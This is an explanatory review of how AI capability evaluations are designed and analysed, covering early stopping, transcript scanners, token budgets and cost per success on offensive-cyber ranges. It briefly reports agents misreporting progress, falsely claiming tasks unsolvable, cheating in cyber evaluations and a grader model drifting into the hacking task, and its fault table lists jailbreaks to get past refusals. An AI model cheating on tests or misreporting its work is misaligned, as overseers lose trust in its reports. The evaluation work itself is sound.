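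Pulling each task's estimate toward the average for its family makes estimates more stable, but it can also hide an unusual ability. Suppose the family averages 5% and the agent solves one task three times out of three. If the average counts as ten runs, the estimate for that task is only 27%. The average should count for far less in a family where the agent either nearly always solves a task or nearly always fails it. If it counts as one run, the estimate is 76%. The model therefore has to allow for tasks with success rates near 0% or 100%. Luettgau and colleagues found that a version that did so fitted the GAIA results better, and they recommend it for agent tests.

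The clearest example of a change in uncertainty comes from question-answer tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging all 8,025 answers gives about 78%, with a standard error of half a percentage point. This average is high mainly because most of the questions tested reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was about midway between the two scores, with an interval wide enough to include both.

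The 78% figure correctly describes those particular answers, but it is far too precise as a prediction for a new kind of task, where the wide interval better reflects the uncertainty. The width of that interval depends heavily on the model's assumptions, because two subjects provide very little evidence of how much performance varies between subjects.

Using a hierarchical model doesn't always change the conclusion. When Luettgau and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, GPT-4o came out ahead on the same two under both the hierarchical model and ordinary t-tests. Inspect offers a simpler remedy, a standard error that allows for clusters of related tasks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published seven months after HiBayES, used neither by default. Its standard method averages the runs of each task rather than counting each run as independent evidence. But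 it treats the tasks themselves as independent, so its error bars may be too narrow where tasks come in families.

### Stopping a test early

Running every task ten times can be wasteful if the result is already clear after three runs. AISI's open-source package optstop therefore decides during a test whether to continue. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes its two stopping rules. The first ends sampling when the 97% credible interval is narrow enough, usually five percentage points wide. This interval contains the true success rate with 97% probability, according to the statistical model. The second rule ends sampling when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. The package applies these rules to repeats of a single task and, using a hierarchical model, to a whole group of tasks.

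Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten repeats. He ran all of the roughly 2,000 trials in each setting and recorded where the software would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%, and by 59% to 84% on pass/fail tests. It would have changed scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most.

Those tests covered maths, science, general knowledge and writing, with no long agent runs. Agent tests usually have far fewer trials to cut. AISI's 2026 comparison of open and closed models used 70 hacking tasks with five attempts each, or 350 runs per model. If those runs were independent and half of them succeeded, the interval would still be about 12 points wide at the end. Only the second rule could stop such a test early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that smaller tests may save less, but that cutting even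 a few trials is worthwhile when each is long and expensive.

The main danger is stopping before a rare success appears. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop by default multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so it collects more data. The nine main tests never triggered this safeguard, since the lowest score was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the test stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, the test ran for 910 trials and the estimate was 0.8%.

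In that experiment, however, the safeguard applied to any estimate below 10%. The run without the safeguard stopped at an estimate of 2.7%, so the safeguard might not have activated in time with the default limit of 1%. The intervals can also be too narrow. In a simulation of the pass/fail model, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

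A precise average can also leave pass@k very uncertain. An interval from 0% to 5% is narrow enough to meet the usual target, but if every task has the same success rate, pass@10 could be anywhere between 0% and 40%. Under the same assumption, an interval from 95% to 100% puts pass@10 at almost exactly 100%. An evaluator looking for rare but dangerous successes could raise the safeguard's limit to 10%, as in the experiment, and accept a smaller saving. AISI also suggests first running optstop on completed tests, or alongside a full run, to check what early stopping would have missed.

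## Reading transcripts to find failed elicitation

Running more attempts makes a pass rate more precise, but it doesn't explain the failures. In October 2025 AISI published a case study of 6,390 agent transcripts, which it had searched for failures not caused by a lack of ability. It argued that a pass rate doesn't show how a model solved a task, whether a bug interfered, or how much more the agent could do with further engineering. A pass rate can also hide differences in safety. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* notes that if two agents have similar scores, one may still be more prone to misreport its progress.

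### The case study

The transcripts came from nine models that two developers released between February 2024 and May 2025. AISI called them A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, from oldest to newest. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 private capture-the-flag tasks, which ranged from novice to expert level. The ReAct agent had a shell, Python, two tools for analysing compiled programs and a tool for submitting flags. A run ended when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens.

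The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024. To find out whether these figures reflected the models' real abilities, staff read failed transcripts from ten tasks and noted signs of bugs or weak elicitation. They then counted messages, tool calls and tokens, and searched for telltale phrases. For a subset of tasks, they also had GPT-4.1 check each message for particular statements, such as a claim that the task was unsolvable. Checking 90 failed transcripts for one statement cost about £30, so checking all 6,390 could have cost up to about £2,100.

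### Refusals

B4 had the most serious problem. About 30% of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of its messages in them were apologetic refusals. B4 usually submitted the refusal as if it were a flag, the software marked it wrong, and the run continued. B4 called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt.

Suppose B4 solved 142 of its 710 attempts (20%) and refused 213 (30%). Leaving out the refusals raises the success rate to 142/497, or 29%, but that is a fair estimate only if the refused attempts would have gone about as well as the others. Without refusals, B4 could have solved anywhere from 20% to 50% of its attempts. AISI concluded that it could not tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it had not attempted.

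Repeated attempts help only if refusals are spread across attempts rather than concentrated on particular tasks. If a model would solve a task half the time but refuses 30% of attempts at random, its success rate per attempt drops to 35%, while its pass@10 drops only from 99.9% to 98.7%. An evaluator therefore needs to know which tasks a model refuses as well as how often it refuses.

For B5, the phrase search found a standard refusal in 10% of transcripts and a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31%. AISI's shorter summary says that one agent "refused to comply with the task" in 10% of attempts. This claim is stronger than the search result, since a model can refuse once and then continue. GPT-4.1 flagged a negligible share of B5's messages on the tasks it checked.

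### Missing tool calls and early surrender

AISI told the models to call a tool in every turn, but two of them did so less than half the time. The tools seem to have worked, because every model managed to call each of them and malformed calls were rare. But models often replied without calling any tool, and the scaffold then prompted them to continue, which used up tokens and filled the context window without advancing the task.

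In some of these replies, the agents gave up. A1, B2 and B3 tended to end up writing long messages saying the task was impossible, asking for help or telling the user what to do. A1 began one of them with "My dearest friend" and blamed a lack of access to the program files. In a check of ten unsolved tasks, B1, B2 and B3 made such statements in 20–60% of their messages.

A model giving up is harder to interpret than a model refusing. It may have run out of ideas, in which case more prompting would only waste tokens. But if A1 could have reached the program files, a better prompt might have made the run succeed.

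### Unused reasoning

AISI set the reasoning models to high effort and allowed them 4,096 reasoning tokens per message. A3 and A4 hardly used this allowance, while B4 and B5 used about as many tokens for reasoning as for output.

The scaffold also gave each model its earlier messages but not its earlier reasoning. More than 75% of B5's messages contained no visible commentary, so it usually had a record of its past commands and their results but not of its reasons for choosing them. This may have lowered B5's performance on long tasks, though AISI did not test that.

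### Which failures were spurious

AISI borrows METR's term "spurious failure" for a failure that would disappear with slightly more elicitation. It did not rerun the failed tasks with the faults fixed, so its data don't show which failures fit this definition. A tentative classification would be:

| Fault | Models | Spurious? | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and policy warnings | B4, B5 | Very likely | Retries, a jailbreak or a version without safeguards |
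| Replies without a tool call | Mainly B1–B3 | Probably, in part | Clearer instructions and prompts to continue |
| Giving up | A1, B2, B3 | Unclear | A hint or a fresh attempt |
| Little use of reasoning | A3, A4 | Unclear | Checking the settings and token counts |
| Repetition, incoherence or switching between approaches | B1–B3, A4 | Probably not, in most cases | A critic or better memory handling |

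AISI recommends that evaluators look for faults using several methods and publish the results of these checks alongside their scores.

An example from outside AISI shows how a fault can affect a ranking. *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026), by the research organisation Transluce, which makes the transcript-analysis tool Docent, investigated why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 11.4 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex in Transluce's runs of the benchmark. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for the older one, and the prompt never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one led by 7 points. That comparison leaves out slow tasks, so it doesn't prove that the newer model was better overall. Telling both models about the limit, or extending it, would be a better test.

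### The Inspect Scout pipeline

AISI worked with Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analysing transcripts. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool can also read transcripts from other software, such as Claude Code. Its basic unit is the scanner, a function that looks for one pattern in a transcript. A scanner can be a text search, such as one for the error "command not found", or instructions to a language model. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains that if agents keep calling a missing tool, the evaluator can make it available.

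Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, demonstrate the method on hacking tests in which a model had done unexpectedly badly:

1. They defined the purpose, which was to check whether anything had made the results invalid.
2. They assembled a database of 1,247 transcripts from four models, leaving out empty and incomplete runs.
3. They read a sample and saw agents decline steps as "too dangerous" or stop halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found some refusals but missed others, because models phrase them differently.
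4. They narrowed the question to refusals.
5. They wrote a scanner that asks a language model to read the whole transcript and choose one of four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) or critical refusal (never attempting it). In trials on a few transcripts, the model sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading it, so they clarified the prompt.
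6. They compared the scanner's labels with a researcher's own labels.
7. They counted the refusals by model. An evaluator could then rerun the affected tasks.

The second step needs care when the aim is to find faults, because a fault in the test environment can leave a run incomplete.

### How accurate the scanner was

On 400 transcripts, the scanner chose the same one of the four labels as the researcher 99% of the time, so it got about four wrong. On the simpler question of whether there was any refusal, it had an F1 score of 0.998. This score combines false alarms and missed cases:

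F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of refusals it correctly flagged, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of refusals it missed. If Dubois and colleagues calculated the score for refusals in this way, 0.998 means one mistake in 400 and at least 200 transcripts with refusals. It is unclear which model achieved this, because they name GPT-5 as the scanner model but credit the score to Claude Sonnet 4.

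The scanner would look less accurate where refusals are rare. Suppose it flags every transcript that contains a refusal and 1% of the rest. If half of 1,000 transcripts contain refusals, about 99% of its flags are correct. If only ten do, it flags those ten and about ten others, so about half of its flags are wrong.

The categories can also be wrong even when agreement is high. While reviewing the results, Dubois and colleagues noticed that some models abandoned tasks and claimed they were unsolvable. The definition of indirect refusal did not explicitly cover this, so they added it and ran the scanner again. They report clearer distinctions but no new error rates. The broader label now covers both evading a task and giving up on it, which an evaluator might need to fix in different ways.

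### What Transect adds

Each Scout scanner covers one question, so the evaluator has to piece the results together. In October 2026, AISI's *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) announced a package built on Scout that combines the results in one interactive report. A shared timeline shows what the agent was doing at each turn, how many tokens it used, when it launched subagents and when context compaction occurred. Reviewers can click a label to see the passage behind it.

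For each family of tests, the evaluator writes a reusable configuration that defines the activities to look for. Some scanners extract recorded facts, such as token counts, without using a language model. Others use one to classify the agent's behaviour. Transect can repeat a classification with the same model or with several models, and an audit shows how often the results agreed.

Pilditch and colleagues tried it on a single run of almost 13 million tokens, in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a machine-learning paper. The agent used subagents 79 times and received 57 messages from a human operator. The timeline showed that the operator mostly helped with permissions during a long opening stretch. Writing and reviewing the manuscript later used about three quarters of the tokens. Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising".

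This pattern might mean that the model had a bias towards routine work, that the scaffold supported research poorly or that the transcript didn't show the model's scientific thinking. Transect can't distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests experiments. For example, an evaluator could grant all the permissions in advance and see whether the agent spends more effort on ideas.

In the case study, Opus 4.7 also labelled the outputs. It classified each one five times, and 82% got the same research-activity label every time. Pilditch and colleagues stress that agreement doesn't show that a label is correct, and they had no human labels to compare with. They also didn't measure whether the report saves reviewers time or helps them find more faults.

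By default, Transect analyses the earliest successful attempt, so an evaluator who wants to know why an agent failed has to select the failed attempts.

### What an automated reader misses

The amount of text a scanner reads at once affects what it can find. In the 2025 study, AISI got more reliable results from single messages than from whole transcripts. Language models also tend to overlook details in the middle of a long text. But a scanner that reads only one message at a time can't detect that an agent keeps switching between approaches, or that it refused at first and then complied.

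A scanner can only assess the text it receives. The 2025 study did not give GPT-4.1 the models' reasoning or tool calls, and Transect's standard activity scanner reads message excerpts of up to 300 characters. Some of the evidence may also be disappearing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening.

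Some faults produce no error message for a scanner to find, such as when an agent needs a debugger but never tries to call one. CAISI gives its reviewer models the intended solution to a task when one is available, which should make these faults easier to notice. The reviewers also rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI averages the ratings. This helps identify doubtful cases, but several models can still make the same mistake.

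An automated analyst can introduce its own errors. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that coding agents may parse data wrongly or cherry-pick examples, and that the final output doesn't reveal this. Scanners that look only for reasons a score is too low would also miss faults that raise it, such as the cheating that AISI found in all its cyber capability evaluations in 2026.

Even a correct label doesn't show that the fault caused the failure. To find out, the evaluator has to fix the fault and run the task again, ideally several times.

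## Token budgets in cyber tests

An evaluator can check whether a tight token budget is causing failures by raising the limit and rerunning the task. In the international exercise, going from 2.5 to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes for two openly released models. AISI and Irregular got a different result when they tried much larger increases on leading models. They published it in March 2026 in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

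### The study with Irregular

AISI and Irregular each ran some of their own private cyber tasks on models released before November 2025 and on models released that month. AISI let each attempt use up to 50 million tokens, 20 times the 2.5 million it had often used before. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the agent's loop. An agent would usually fill its context window before using 50 million tokens, so AISI added context compaction, and Irregular did something similar.

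They then plotted the share of attempts that had succeeded by each point in the budget. An attempt that succeeds after 12 million tokens counts as a failure under a 10 million cap and as a success under a 20 million cap, so one set of long runs gives a score for every smaller budget. This only works if the agent would have behaved the same way under the smaller cap, which may not be true if it has access to its remaining token count.

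Older and newer models both gained from larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more. AISI and Irregular concluded that recent models can productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field. Earlier models tended to lose track of their work, recover badly from mistakes and plan poorly over long runs, so extra tokens mostly added cost.

On about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents found no solution within 10 million tokens but found one within 50 million. Some of these solutions may have come late by chance. If the only success on a task came after 15 million tokens, a few more attempts might have produced one after 8 million. The 8% is therefore a rough estimate of the share of tasks that need the larger budget.

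Individual runs were fairly cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's average cost ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few. Testing becomes expensive because it takes many runs. At AISI's average, 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000 per model.

AISI acknowledges that the study covers only hacking, and that results from METR suggest some software tasks may not scale the same way. The samples were large enough to show that budgets matter but too small to measure success rates precisely. AISI also could not separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. Newer models gained more with the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the model matters, but compaction may have suited them better. Running both generations with and without compaction would help separate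 the two effects.

Irregular's earlier results have the same problem. Success rates on its hard private tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* attributes the rise to better reasoning, better training data and changes in scaffolding.

### Why the next gain costs more

AISI found that its success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the budget. If T is the number of tokens allowed per attempt, then

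success rate ≈ a + b log₂ T,

where b is the gain from each doubling. Going from 1 to 2 million tokens adds as much as going from 25 to 50 million, although the second step uses up to 25 times as many extra tokens.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two points, so the success rate rises by about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the following 5.4 would take 100 million more. Reaching 50% would take a budget of about 650 million tokens.

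A curve like this appears when each doubling of the token budget adds the same number of successful attempts, so that as many succeed between 5 and 10 million tokens as between 10 and 20 million. It has to flatten eventually, because no success rate can exceed 100%, and it may flatten much earlier if the remaining tasks are beyond the model. AISI suggests evaluators may need to extrapolate from short runs to long ones to save money. This is risky because a short run may end before the curve flattens.

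Some evaluators avoid choosing a budget by reporting the score at the plateau, where using more tokens stops raising it. METR (2026) points out that this score is not well defined if performance never levels off. In that case, evaluators can publish the whole curve of score against tokens. AISI asks them at least to state their limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, so that readers can tell an incapable model from one that was tightly limited.

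A larger budget doesn't necessarily change how models rank. In its comparison of open and closed models, AISI also ran all 96 of its tasks with 50 million tokens per task. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the same closed models as they had with 2.5 million tokens.

A user can also spend the money on several short attempts instead of one long one. For the price of a full 50 million-token run, the model in AISI's example could make 25 attempts of 2 million tokens. If it has a 5% chance of solving a given task on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 72% (1 − 0.95^25), compared with 30% for one long run. But if it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, the short attempts would still solve only 5% of the tasks. An evaluator who wants to find everything a model can do should therefore try both long runs and repeated short ones.

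### Cost per success

AISI and Irregular compare budgets using a measure that Irregular had proposed in Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successful attempts.

If each attempt costs $1 and 1% of attempts succeed, a success costs $100 on average. A 1% success rate sounds harmless, but many attackers could afford $100. Irregular gives figures for one model on two of its challenges:

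| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Irregular argues that evaluators should treat challenges like these as practically solved. But the dollar figures may be very uncertain. A 4.16% success rate is equivalent to one success in 24 attempts. If Irregular made only 24 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.1% to 21%. At $40 a run, the average cost per success could then be between about $190 and $38,000.

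Like pass@k, cost per success suits attackers who can easily retry or move on to another target. It is less useful for a state attacking one well-defended system. Prices also change, so Irregular suggests publishing token counts alongside dollar costs. If a model never solves a challenge, there is no cost per success to report, so Irregular wants evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up. That amount matters because a failure after $10,000 of tokens is much stronger evidence of inability than a failure after $2.

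Models with the same success rate can also differ in cost per success. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28.

To choose a budget, an evaluator can calculate the cost per success at several caps and look for the lowest figure. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at one challenge, with a cap of 50 million tokens and a price of $1 per million. Four attempts succeed after 5 million tokens, 16 after 10 million, ten after 20 million and three after 50 million. The other 67 fail. The results at each cap would be:

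| Token cap | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 4 | $500 | $125 |
| 10 million | 20 | $980 | $49 |
| 20 million | 30 | $1,780 | $59 |
| 50 million | 33 | $3,880 | $118 |

With a cap of 10 million tokens, for instance, four attempts stop at $5 and the other 96 use the full $10, for a total of $980. This is the cheapest cap, because a lower one cuts off most of the attempts that would have succeeded and a higher one spends too much on attempts that will fail. On their difficult challenges, AISI and Irregular also saw costs fall and then rise as the cap increased.

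AISI recommends finding this minimum to get the best estimate of capability without overspending. But the minimum is a better guide to the cost of an attack than to the model's capability. In the example, an evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would report a success rate of 20% instead of 33%.

The difference can be larger when the success rate rises with the logarithm of the token budget, T. Let T₀ be the budget at which the fitted line rises above zero. If most attempts fail and use their whole budget, the number of tokens used per success is proportional to T / ln(T/T₀), which is lowest at T = e × T₀, or about 2.7 times T₀. For the model that goes from 5% to 30%, that budget would be about 3 million tokens. The model succeeds only about 8% of the time there, so an evaluator needs a much larger budget to find out how capable it is.

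### Two simulated networks

Most capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack on a company may need dozens of linked steps. AISI tests agents on multi-step attacks using two cyber ranges: The Last Ones, the corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, and Cooling Tower, an industrial control system that takes seven. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which AISI published in March 2026, reports results for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

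With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, again roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget. A user can get this gain by spending more money, without any technical skill. Opus 4.6 probably made the 59% gain, since that would raise its average from 9.8 to 15.6 steps, and AISI later reported an average of 16 for that model.

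On those figures, a tenfold increase in the token budget let Opus 4.6 complete about six more steps. If that trend had continued, completing the other 16 steps would have taken several hundred times as many tokens and cost tens of thousands of dollars per run. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole range in April within 100 million tokens, so waiting two months for a better model helped far more than any affordable increase in the budget would have.

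The number of steps also gives a flattering picture of progress. The best run in the March study completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but AISI estimated that these would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the full attack, or 43%. (AISI has since put the full attack at about 20 hours.)

The evidence is thinner at high budgets. In AISI's April chart, the averages for Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex come from 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five runs beyond that. AISI did not run GPT-4o past 10 million. The March study reports no plateau, but the news site The Decoder notes that GPT-4o's curve in a later chart flattens early, so the finding applies mainly to newer models.

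Cooling Tower was much harder. The most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and no run got past the third. When a model stalls on a range, the number of steps it completed doesn't show why. AISI notes that the model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or be unable to keep a long attack organised.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

By April AISI was using larger budgets in its regular testing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* set a cap of 50 million tokens for the two harder levels of capture-the-flag tasks and kept the old cap of 2.5 million for the two easier levels. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. A year earlier, no model could complete any of these tasks.

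Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI expected it to do better with more than 100 million tokens. It did not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the result shows little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

AISI then received a later checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The result on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by at least three successes about 26% of the time. No model had completed Cooling Tower before, so the three successes there make a real improvement more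 likely.

AISI concluded that capabilities can jump without a new model release. This complicates pre-release testing, because a developer may continue training after the evaluator has finished. Testing the final version, at least briefly, on the tasks the earlier version came closest to completing would reduce the risk of missing such a jump.

GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. Its results on other tests show how a token cap can hide an ability. AISI has six separate hacking tasks that would each take an expert over eight hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth every time. AISI keeps the cap when estimating time horizons because it makes models easier to compare.

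### Harder ranges

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are easier than most real targets. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. According to AISI and CAISI, The Last Ones was also deliberately built with a path for the attacker to find.

Large budgets may be less useful against a defended network, because a long attack gives defenders more time to notice it. Suppose every 10 million tokens carries a 10% chance of detection. A run of 100 million tokens would then go unnoticed only 35% of the time (0.9^10). AISI plans to test models on ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which would show how much detection reduces the benefit of a large budget.

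The Zero Energy range removes some of the older ranges' weaknesses, with stronger security controls and no route planted by AISI. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. A full run on The Last Ones, an easier range, cost more with Opus 4.6, at $85, and that model never completed the range.

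Twelve successes out of 12 are strong evidence of ability, though a model with a true success rate of 78% would get that result about 5% of the time. Thesis9 reports that a mistake in the set-up also gave the model a head start, and there was still no security team watching the network. AISI would have to repeat the test without the mistake to find out how much the head start helped.

Once a model solves a range every time, a larger budget cannot raise its score, but its cost per success can still distinguish it from other models. In September 2026, Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the newer model's successful runs were substantially cheaper, assuming the same price per token. GPT-6 Astra also solved more challenges, but most medium and hard ones remained unsolved.

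## The study of test-time compute across seven benchmarks

AISI had found in its cyber tests that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, but it was unclear whether the same was true of other kinds of work. In June 2026, researchers mostly from AISI published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a wider study of test-time compute (the computation a model uses while it works on a task). The study covered software engineering, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge as well as hacking.

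### The design

The main experiment used three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted tasks from five benchmarks:

- Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of practical jobs on the command line.
- SWE-Bench Pro asks the agent to change the code of real software projects.
- FrontierMath contains expert-level maths problems, which the agent answers by submitting a short program.
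- Humanity's Last Exam asks very hard questions from many academic subjects.
- HealthBench presents medical conversations and scores the replies against criteria written by doctors. The study used its hard subset.

The agents had a shell and Python for the first three benchmarks and no tools for the other two. McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's earlier runs on 71 capture-the-flag tasks (ten models) and on The Last Ones (five models). In total, the study covers seven benchmarks and 12 models, though only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have results on all seven.

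Every model in the main experiment ran in the same ReAct agent, built in Inspect. Three features let the agent work for longer than usual. It had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. Context compaction summarised the earlier conversation once it passed 130,000 tokens. The agent could also submit up to 999 answers, although the run ended early if a separate model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent.

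McFadyen and colleagues ran each task under two conditions. Without feedback, the agent was told only that its answer had been saved, and it continued until it ran out of tokens or began to repeat itself. With oracle feedback, it was told whether each answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run stopped at the first fully correct answer. Each of the six models ran each task five times in each condition, for 23,880 runs in total.

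### A score for every budget

The study's main result is a curve for each model and benchmark. For run i, let sᵢ be the score of its best submission, which on most benchmarks is 1 if any submission was right and 0 otherwise. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. The run's curve is then

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

and the curve for the benchmark is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all runs.

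Suppose an agent attempts a task five times, with a cap of 10 million tokens per run. Four runs succeed, after 0.4, 2, 3 and 8 million tokens, and the fifth fails. The curve is at 20% at 1 million tokens, 60% at 5 million and 80% at 10 million. An evaluator with a cap of 1 million would have reported a success rate of 20%.

AISI's July 2026 post *More compute, more capability* calls this a capability curve. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the reported score is only a lower bound. The best way to work on a task depends on the budget, so METR suggests telling both agents and human participants their budget and how their work will be scored.

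### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues wanted to know how much evaluators miss at their usual budgets. Published tests on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro usually limit time or turns instead of tokens, so the researchers checked how many tokens their own agents had used by the time those limits would have applied. When this gave a range of token counts, they measured the gain starting from the highest count.

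The last column below converts each gain into points per tenfold increase in tokens, assuming the curve rises evenly on a logarithmic scale.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (upper end) | Cap in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
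| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on Terminal-Bench is misleading because it reflects an increase from only 7.3 million to 10 million tokens. For each tenfold increase in tokens, scores rose nearly as much as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the cap. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench had mostly levelled off.

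The two large gains are uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues give margins of about ±11 points for FrontierMath and ±10 for Humanity's Last Exam, nearly as large as the gains. On FrontierMath, one task is worth eight points, so the average gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half tasks. The problems came from the public part of the benchmark, which newer models may have seen in training.

The study also classified a curve as flat if it rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens between half the cap and the full cap, and as still rising otherwise. A flat curve could therefore rise by only 0.3 points over that last doubling. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per model in each condition, a single late success adds 1.7 points, which is enough to classify the curve as rising. The finding that the two oldest models levelled off earlier on FrontierMath than the newer ones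 is therefore suggestive at best. The capture-the-flag tasks are better evidence of continued growth, since all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

### Why the July post reports larger gains

In its July post, AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but the paper's gains on these benchmarks were 1.3 and 0.3 points. For Humanity's Last Exam, the post reports an improvement of about 22%, with the budget capped at 5 million tokens.

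Part of the difference is that some figures are relative increases and others are in percentage points. The curve can never fall as the budget grows, so the average gain on Humanity's Last Exam between 1 and 5 million tokens can't exceed the gain between 64,000 and 5 million, which was 11.9 percentage points. The 22% must therefore be a relative increase, and the 25% for software probably is too. On Terminal-Bench, the models solved about 66% of tasks in a single run at 10 million tokens. A 25% relative increase to that level would start from about 53%, a gain of 13 points.

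The different starting points explain most of the remaining difference between the post's and the paper's figures. On a logarithmic scale, the range from 7.3 to 10 million tokens is only 14% of the range from 1 to 10 million. If a gain of 13 points were spread evenly over the larger range, 1.8 points would fall in the smaller one, close to the 1.3 in the paper. For SWE-Bench Pro, the two ranges don't overlap, because the post's comparison stops at 10 million tokens and the paper's starts at 16 million.

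Both results can therefore be correct, but they apply to evaluators with different token budgets. An evaluator who already allows 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro gains almost nothing by doubling the budget, while one who stops at 1 million misses about a fifth of the successes the same agents would have had at 10 million (1 − 1/1.25).

The lower starting point is closer to common practice on Terminal-Bench. The 7.3 million token figure corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but the median limit is 15 minutes. At ten minutes, the study's agents had used about 0.9 million tokens. The paper's conclusion that software benchmarks have little headroom left therefore holds for published tests with the most generous limits, but understates the headroom in many others.

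### Repeated submissions

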